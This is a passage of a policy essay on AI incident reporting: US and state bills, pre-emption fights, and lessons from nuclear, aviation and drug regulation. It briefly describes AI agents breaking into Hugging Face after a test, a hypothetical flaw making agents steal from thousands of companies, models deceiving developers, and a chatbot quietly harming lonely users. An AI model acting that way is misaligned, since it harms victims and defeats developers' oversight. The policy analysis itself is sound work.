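The FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July, has wider support. It had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). It would require incident reports and independent audits, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. State attorneys general could choose to receive the reports and help enforce the duty, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026).

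However, the bill as introduced would have stopped states from creating new reporting duties, so a weak federal rule could have kept reporting requirements at their current level. Trahan's revised outline of 19 November would override only weaker state laws and would widen incident reporting. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not yet agreed to her changes.

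A rule proposed after a focusing event may not cover that event. Moran and Democrat Ted Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the breach of Hugging Face. The bill would require incident reports within 15 days, but only for systems that companies offer to others, and only for incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026)). The Hugging Face breach began inside a test, so the bill might not have covered it.

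A narrower Senate bill from Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, would require the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers to report acute national security risks within 72 hours, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026). Senator Maria Cantwell, who may soon chair the Commerce Committee, has a broader plan. It would require developers to report loss of control over agents and failures of critical safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*.

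President Trump is the main obstacle. In September he said existing powers were adequate, which Reuters took to mean that he wouldn't sign new AI rules (*US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, 2026). Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Even if they all voted for a bill, they would need four Republican senators to get past a filibuster. Overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans if every member voted.

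That is a lot of Republicans, but a reporting duty is among the easier AI rules for them to accept, since it doesn't stop a company from building or selling anything. Supporters can also attach it to a bill the president wants, as supporters of cyberattack reporting tried to do. States can pass their own reporting laws without his signature, and Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November.

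### What developers say they want

New duties pass more easily when the companies they bind stop resisting, as trade groups did over cyberattacks. Some AI developers have become less resistant. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in 2025, though it preferred a federal standard. OpenAI, which had opposed the state's earlier bill, called on 9 September 2026 for mandatory national safety rules, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*.

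AI companies also have self-interested reasons to support national incident reporting. One national rule is cheaper to follow than several state ones. Careful companies also suffer when a careless one causes a scandal, and McGregor argued to Bloomberg Government that government statistics help customers tell them apart. He thinks people trust airlines partly because the government counts accidents. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, a nonprofit, adds that a company that took part in reporting and acted on the lessons could show a court that it had behaved reasonably.

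This support may not extend to a strict rule. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) says it is unclear how much oversight the companies would accept. Moran's press release, carried in the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, includes two outside endorsements, both from advocacy groups, not developers. The industry's own forum still wants near-miss reporting to stay mostly voluntary. So developers have made a federal reporting duty more likely, but it would probably be narrower than the one Moran proposes.

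### Signs to look for by the end of 2028

More bills, voluntary promises or incident reports would not confirm the prediction, because none of them means that the rules have tightened. These developments would:

- Congress passes a reporting duty with a penalty, and it takes effect. The second part matters because the cyberattack law of 2022 still has no final rule in force.
- California, New York or Illinois makes the theft of weights or a serious loss of control reportable even when nobody is hurt.
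- The EU's duty for high-risk systems starts on 2 December 2027, without another postponement.
- A government penalizes a developer for hiding an incident, or an outside body investigates one with the power to demand logs.

I would count the prediction as largely confirmed if the first two happened and no major regime loosened. The first alone could weaken reporting if the federal law replaced state rules with a higher threshold.

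If Congress acts a few months after an AI system causes a disaster, the rules will have tightened as they did after Three Mile Island, but that will be weak evidence that growing capability was the cause. A strict federal law passed after two years without a disaster would be much better evidence for Strad's explanation.

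## The case that AI will take a different course

The prediction could fail in three ways. AI may be too unlike reactors, aircraft and drugs for the same kind of reporting to work. Politics may stop or reverse the tightening. Or the rules may tighten after a disaster, as they did before, but too late to do much good.

### How AI differs from the older industries

Unlike a reactor or an airliner, one AI model can do many different jobs, such as writing code, screening job applicants and advising patients. This mostly affects who must report, because the developer, a cloud company and the business that built a product on the model may each notice part of a failure. Sidhu and colleagues point out that none of them can see all of it. Aviation has a milder version of this problem, which European law addresses by requiring many kinds of staff to report. Deciding who should receive the reports is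 harder, since no single regulator understands hospitals, banks and power grids.

The harm is also often spread thinly over many people. This affects the reporting threshold, because most rules define a reportable event by what happened on one occasion.

The threshold becomes harder still to apply when one flaw recurs across millions of uses. Suppose a flaw leads copies of an AI agent to steal $100,000 from each of 20,000 companies. California's law and the proposed federal FRONTIER Act both define a catastrophic risk partly by $1 billion of damage in "a single incident". The thefts total $2 billion, which exceeds the threshold if they count as one incident but not if each counts separately. Neither text explains how to count them.

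The causes of AI incidents can be hard to reconstruct, which affects who can usefully investigate them. Investigators can't open up a model and find the broken part, but they can run an identical copy thousands of times in the same situation, which no crash investigator can do with an airliner. This requires good logs, and Sidhu and colleagues warn that current agents' memory systems may not record enough.

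The precedents from other industries apply least well to open-weight models. Developers publish the weights of these models, so anyone can run a copy privately, and the developer can't see what the copies do or withdraw them. When the Therac-25 proved dangerous, its maker could at least write to the 11 clinics that had one. A law could require whoever runs the model to report incidents, as Congress did with hospitals in 1990, but a criminal won't report his own misuse, so a penalty for failing to report may have little effect.

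*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined 962 cases in the AI Incident Database and found signs that cases with no known developer or deployer, mostly deepfakes, provoked the strongest calls for legislation. But a law against deepfakes would probably ban conduct rather than require incident reports, since there is often nobody to file them.

### An agent that breaks into a company

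Most of these differences matter little for a break-in like the one at Hugging Face. It happened on a specific date, the victim noticed it, and the operator had logs. Lawmakers could cover it by changing a few words in the existing definitions. Hugging Face couldn't tell whose agents had attacked it, but requiring the operator as well as the victim to report would solve that problem if the operator was monitoring its agents.

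Now suppose the attacker had downloaded an open-weight model and run it on rented computers. The victim could still report the damage, and the cloud company might have billing records, but the model's developer would know nothing, and perhaps only the attacker would ever see the instructions the agent received. The report would help other potential victims, but other developers would learn much less from it about why the agent behaved as it did. That loss matters, though governments already collect reports of cyberattacks by unknown attackers and find them useful.

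### A chatbot that slowly harms its users

The older model of reporting works much worse for slow psychological harm. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, of whom 200,000 would go to hospital with depression in a given year anyway. The chatbot makes some lonely people more withdrawn, and another 2,000 go to hospital. Nobody can tell which 2,000 cases the chatbot caused, and there is no moment when a 72-hour reporting deadline could start. In each case, the company could honestly say it had no reason to blame its product.

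None of California's four kinds of incident would cover this. The EU's definition includes serious harm to health, but the developer would first have to connect the harm with the chatbot. Automated monitoring may not help much. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Those services have staff watching for faults, but when harm is diffuse, detection may depend entirely on the people who suffer it.

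One objection is that drugs cause diffuse harm too. Thalidomide was comparatively easy to catch because the deformities it caused were otherwise rare. Vioxx caused heart attacks, which are common among older people, so doctors could not tell from one patient that the drug was responsible. A clinical trial showed that it was by comparing people who took Vioxx with people who took a placebo.

Drug regulators also look for patterns in the reports they receive. If liver failure makes up 4% of the reports about one drug and 1% of the reports about all others, the fourfold difference is a reason to look more closely. It isn't proof that the drug is the cause, because a news story about liver failure can prompt many reports by itself.

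Both methods could work for chatbots. Software companies already give different versions of a product to different users to see which one people use more, and they could compare users' wellbeing in the same way. But outsiders lack data. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* that without figures on use, a rising count of AI incidents can't show whether each use has become more dangerous.

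They tested this on self-driving cars, because California makes companies that test them report both collisions and miles driven. The AI Incident Database, which relies on the news, held only 75 self-driving car incidents from July 2014 to February 2025. It had none for 57% of the months, and reports arrived 170 days late on average. Deepfakes had no equivalent of miles driven, so the researchers estimated use from how many people had starred the software on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They concluded that no statistical model could estimate the risk from such data without a panel of experts.

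American drug companies must tell the FDA each year how much of a drug they have distributed. The American laws on AI incidents require no comparable figures, such as the number of users or the hours they spend with a chatbot. A state could tighten its rules on all six measures of strictness and still miss the 2,000 patients, because it would be requiring faster reports of events that nobody can identify.

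The two examples suggest that AI reporting rules may split, much as medicine's did, into strict duties to report break-ins and weak ones to report slow harm to individuals. Richards and colleagues found tentative evidence of a similar split, in that organisations harmed by AI tended to get fuller responses than individual users, although only 48 incidents in the database had any formal response.

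### Federal attempts to override state laws

The political argument is that Congress could abolish the binding American duties on frontier developers, because they are state laws and Congress can override state law, which lawyers call pre-emption. It had not done so by early December 2026. Two Broadband Breakfast profiles, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) and *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), trace most of the attempts at pre-emption.

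| Date | Attempt | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | A ten-year ban on state AI laws, in a budget bill | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| December 2025 | Executive Order 14365, which tells the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and denies some broadband money to states with "onerous" ones | In force, but it cannot repeal a state law |
| March 2026 | A White House plan for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | Not law |
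| June 2026 | A House draft that would freeze state AI laws for three years | Its sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act the next month |
| July 2026 | An FTC statement that federal rules displace conflicting state AI laws | Still a proposal |
| July 2026 | The FRONTIER Act, which would bar new state duties on incident reporting | Not passed, and one sponsor is rewriting it |

Pressure from Washington has worked better on individual states. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, proposed a law that would have made large developers report safety incidents to the state within 15 days. In February the White House wrote to the leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill had passed a state House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*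 (2026). Colorado replaced its broad AI law in May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits against it from xAI and the Justice Department.

These victories may not last. Fiefia defeated a sitting state senator in June with 69.5% of the vote and plans to bring his bill back. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law even though the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, asked him to veto it.

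Pre-emption also does not necessarily loosen reporting. Federal law largely keeps American states out of nuclear and flight safety, and reporting in both industries is strict. The effect depends on the rule that replaces the state ones. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as the kind that the FRONTIER Act's pre-emption clause targets. Yet the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would make developers report the theft of a model's weights, or a loss of control, even if nobody was hurt. All three states require a report in these cases only if someone was killed or injured. Developers would have 72 hours to report from the time they reasonably believed an incident had happened.

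So the bill would have lowered the reporting threshold for the whole country while stopping states from going further. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a watchdog group, said the June draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling" (Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). Part of the FRONTIER Act's ceiling could also weaken, because the act would let a Commerce Department official raise, but not lower, the amount of computing that brings a model under the law. If developers learn to train equally dangerous models with less computing than that, the official could not add them.

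Trahan's November outline, which would keep stricter state laws, answers Haworth's objection, but it removes much of what the industry wanted and makes a deal harder. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that none of the three speakers at a debate in Washington on 1 December, who came from industry, a privacy group and a state legislature, predicted a comprehensive federal AI law within a year. Fiefia, one of the speakers, objected even to a temporary freeze on state laws, saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI."

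### Burden, competition and secrecy

Matt Schruers, who runs CCIA, said in the same debate that pre-emption "for its own sake is not really an objective" and that companies need one consistent national approach. He worried that conflicting definitions would cost small businesses most. His group estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035.

That estimate has little to do with incident reporting. About $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects from faster adoption of AI, based on assumptions the group chose itself. CCIA also counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, but very few of them require developers to report incidents. The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois apply only to developers of the largest models, which few small businesses could afford to train. A developer could satisfy all three states'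 deadlines by meeting the shortest one.

Competition with China is a more serious political argument, because nobody wants to be blamed for losing. If American developers have to stop work to answer questions after every mishap, Chinese developers might overtake them. But filing a report takes little time compared with training a model, and China itself requires companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents within four hours. An investigation that halted training would delay developers far more, so the objection applies mainly to what the state does after it receives a report.

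Some Republicans, however, see competition as a reason for guardrails. In a statement that Rep. Trahan's office released, Representative Erin Houchin, who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, said the July break-out was the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". She added that both innovation and guardrails were needed to "stay ahead of our adversaries".

Companies have a better case for secrecy. A published account of how thieves took a model's weights could help the next thieves. Lawmakers have mostly responded by keeping reports private, and the FRONTIER Act would show them only to officials with a specific need. Moran's bill would keep reports out of court to address the fear of lawsuits. These objections are therefore more likely to limit publication than to prevent a duty to report.

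Defenders of the prediction reply that utilities, device makers and airlines also complained about the burden for decades and still have to report. This is true, but the history supports only a modest version of the reply. American hospitals avoided a general federal duty to report in 2005, and nuclear operators twice replaced a planned mandatory database with a voluntary one. Objectors often failed to prevent a rule but got the threshold they wanted. Lawmakers in California and New York also removed most near misses from their bills before the laws took effect. Reversals are possible too, since Europe has postponed one AI reporting duty and the United States has loosened its order on automated vehicles.

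Public opinion makes a complete reversal less likely. A survey cited in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) found that 65% of Americans, including 53% of Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Lau and colleagues report that more than half of voters in a November exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice, and that Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has called for mandatory incident reporting. However, voters who are angry about a nearby data centre may not care about rules for reporting incidents such as the theft of a model.

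### Why the older course may be too slow

Other critics accept that disasters tighten the rules and think this is the problem. Three Mile Island wrecked one reactor, and the NRC then had nearly 11 months to write a permanent reporting rule while it inspected the others. After the second 737 MAX crash, governments grounded the aircraft. People could learn from these disasters because the damage was limited and somebody could stop the machines.

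An AI disaster might offer neither advantage. Thousands of copies of a model can act at once, and nobody can withdraw a model once its weights are on other people's computers. Governments also move slowly even after agreeing to act, as the long delay to the American cyberattack reporting rule shows. OpenAI's cyber ratings for its models rose from High to Critical in about seven months, less time than the NRC needed for its rule.

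In a 2022 paper, the philosopher Toby Ord studied the Manhattan Project's secrecy, which Soviet spies defeated. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, he concluded that the leading AI team could not count on being far enough ahead of its rivals to leave its safety work until the end. Lawmakers who plan to write reporting rules once the danger is obvious are similarly counting on having time.

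On this view, the duty to report near misses should be in place before the first catastrophe. Suppose that 300 near misses happen for every harmful event, the upper estimate from the older industries, and that they come in random order. Then about 300 near misses would precede the first harmful event on average, and the chance that the harmful event came first would be about 1 in 300. If companies had to report only harm, the regulator would learn of none of those near misses. If they also had to report near misses, and noticed and reported even a tenth of them, it would learn of about 30.

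Nobody knows the ratio for AI, though, and it could be much lower because a capable agent's first attempt at something dangerous might succeed. Somebody would also have to act on the 30 reports, and the NRC failed to act after Davis-Besse.

### The risk of asking for the wrong data

The main counterargument is that reporting rules written before people have experience with incidents may collect the wrong information. Sidhu and colleagues give the example of a scheme that classifies AI failures by technical method. If it had been designed before the transformer (the design behind today's language models), most incidents would now fall under "other". Revising the scheme often enough to keep up would make it hard to compare one year with the next.

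California has already had this problem. Its law covers events that cause no harm only if a model deceives its developer, but the most prominent incidents of the law's first summer were break-ins at other organisations. A law that covers the wrong events can be worse than none for a while, because officials may take an absence of reports as good news.

Waiting also has drawbacks, however, and careful drafting can reduce the risk. The European Commission's report template starts with what went wrong and the likely cause, and leaves the root cause for a later report. The FRONTIER Act would let the official who receives reports add questions by regulation. Sidhu and colleagues warn that open questions with little guidance may produce useless answers unless somebody investigates afterwards. They also warn that keeping detailed logs raises privacy problems because the logs contain people's conversations.

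Regulators would probably do better to impose a broad reporting duty with few questions and strictly require companies to keep their logs, because they can replace a bad question the following year but can't recover deleted logs.

### What nuclear comparisons can establish

Most of these arguments rely on comparisons with older technology, so their strength depends on how much such comparisons can prove. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that many do not need the two technologies to be closely alike. Some borrow concepts such as deterrence, and some use nuclear history as a warning. For instance, the Baruch Plan of 1946 would have put atomic energy under international control, but the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve America's lead. Others cite such plans to show that serious people once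 considered radical proposals and could do so again.

These uses are all legitimate, but none is a prediction. To forecast that AI reporting will tighten because nuclear reporting did, we would have to show that the same causes are at work. The review lists several obstacles to this. There is only one nuclear history, so nobody can check what would have happened without the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Private companies develop AI software quickly, while governments controlled nuclear technology from the start. Nothing has yet produced the agreement about AI's dangers that Hiroshima produced about the bomb.

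The review also excluded works that made no recommendations for governing AI, so it might have left out a history that concluded nuclear power had nothing to teach. Most of the 43 works it included concern weapons, strategy or international institutions. Those on domestic safety regulation are a newer group, and the review relies on Ortega alone for incident reporting. Its optimism about copying domestic safety rules therefore rests on a small literature, most of it written to find lessons.

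Nuclear history can show that a particular failure is possible, such as a regulator failing to act on a warning. That is enough to justify designing against the failure, but the history can't show that Congress will pass a law.

### Evidence that would settle the disagreements

The three views disagree with the prediction about different facts, and some of these are easier to check than others.

| Question | If the answer is no | What would settle it |
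|---|---|---|
| Can investigators usually trace a serious AI incident to an operator and a cause? | Reporting may produce records of damage with few lessons | Outside investigations of the first few dozen reports under the European and state laws |
| Can anyone measure slow harm from chatbots? | Strict duties will probably cover only sudden events | A trial that compares users' health under different versions, with figures on use |
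| Would a federal law keep a threshold at least as strict as California's? | Pre-emption would reverse the tightening | The final text of the FRONTIER Act or a rival bill |
| Can lawmakers extend the rules to near misses without a catastrophe? | The older course may be too slow | A binding near-miss duty in force before any AI disaster |
| Do near misses give warning of AI catastrophes? | An early near-miss duty would be worth much less | Several years of near-miss reports, compared with later serious incidents |

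The prediction and the view that the older course is too slow both expect rules to tighten after a catastrophe, but they differ over whether that would still help. Studying the near-miss question is the closest we can come to testing this without a catastrophe, and that can't begin until someone is collecting reports. If agents repeatedly probe a type of system before one of them does serious damage there, even a few years of records should show it.
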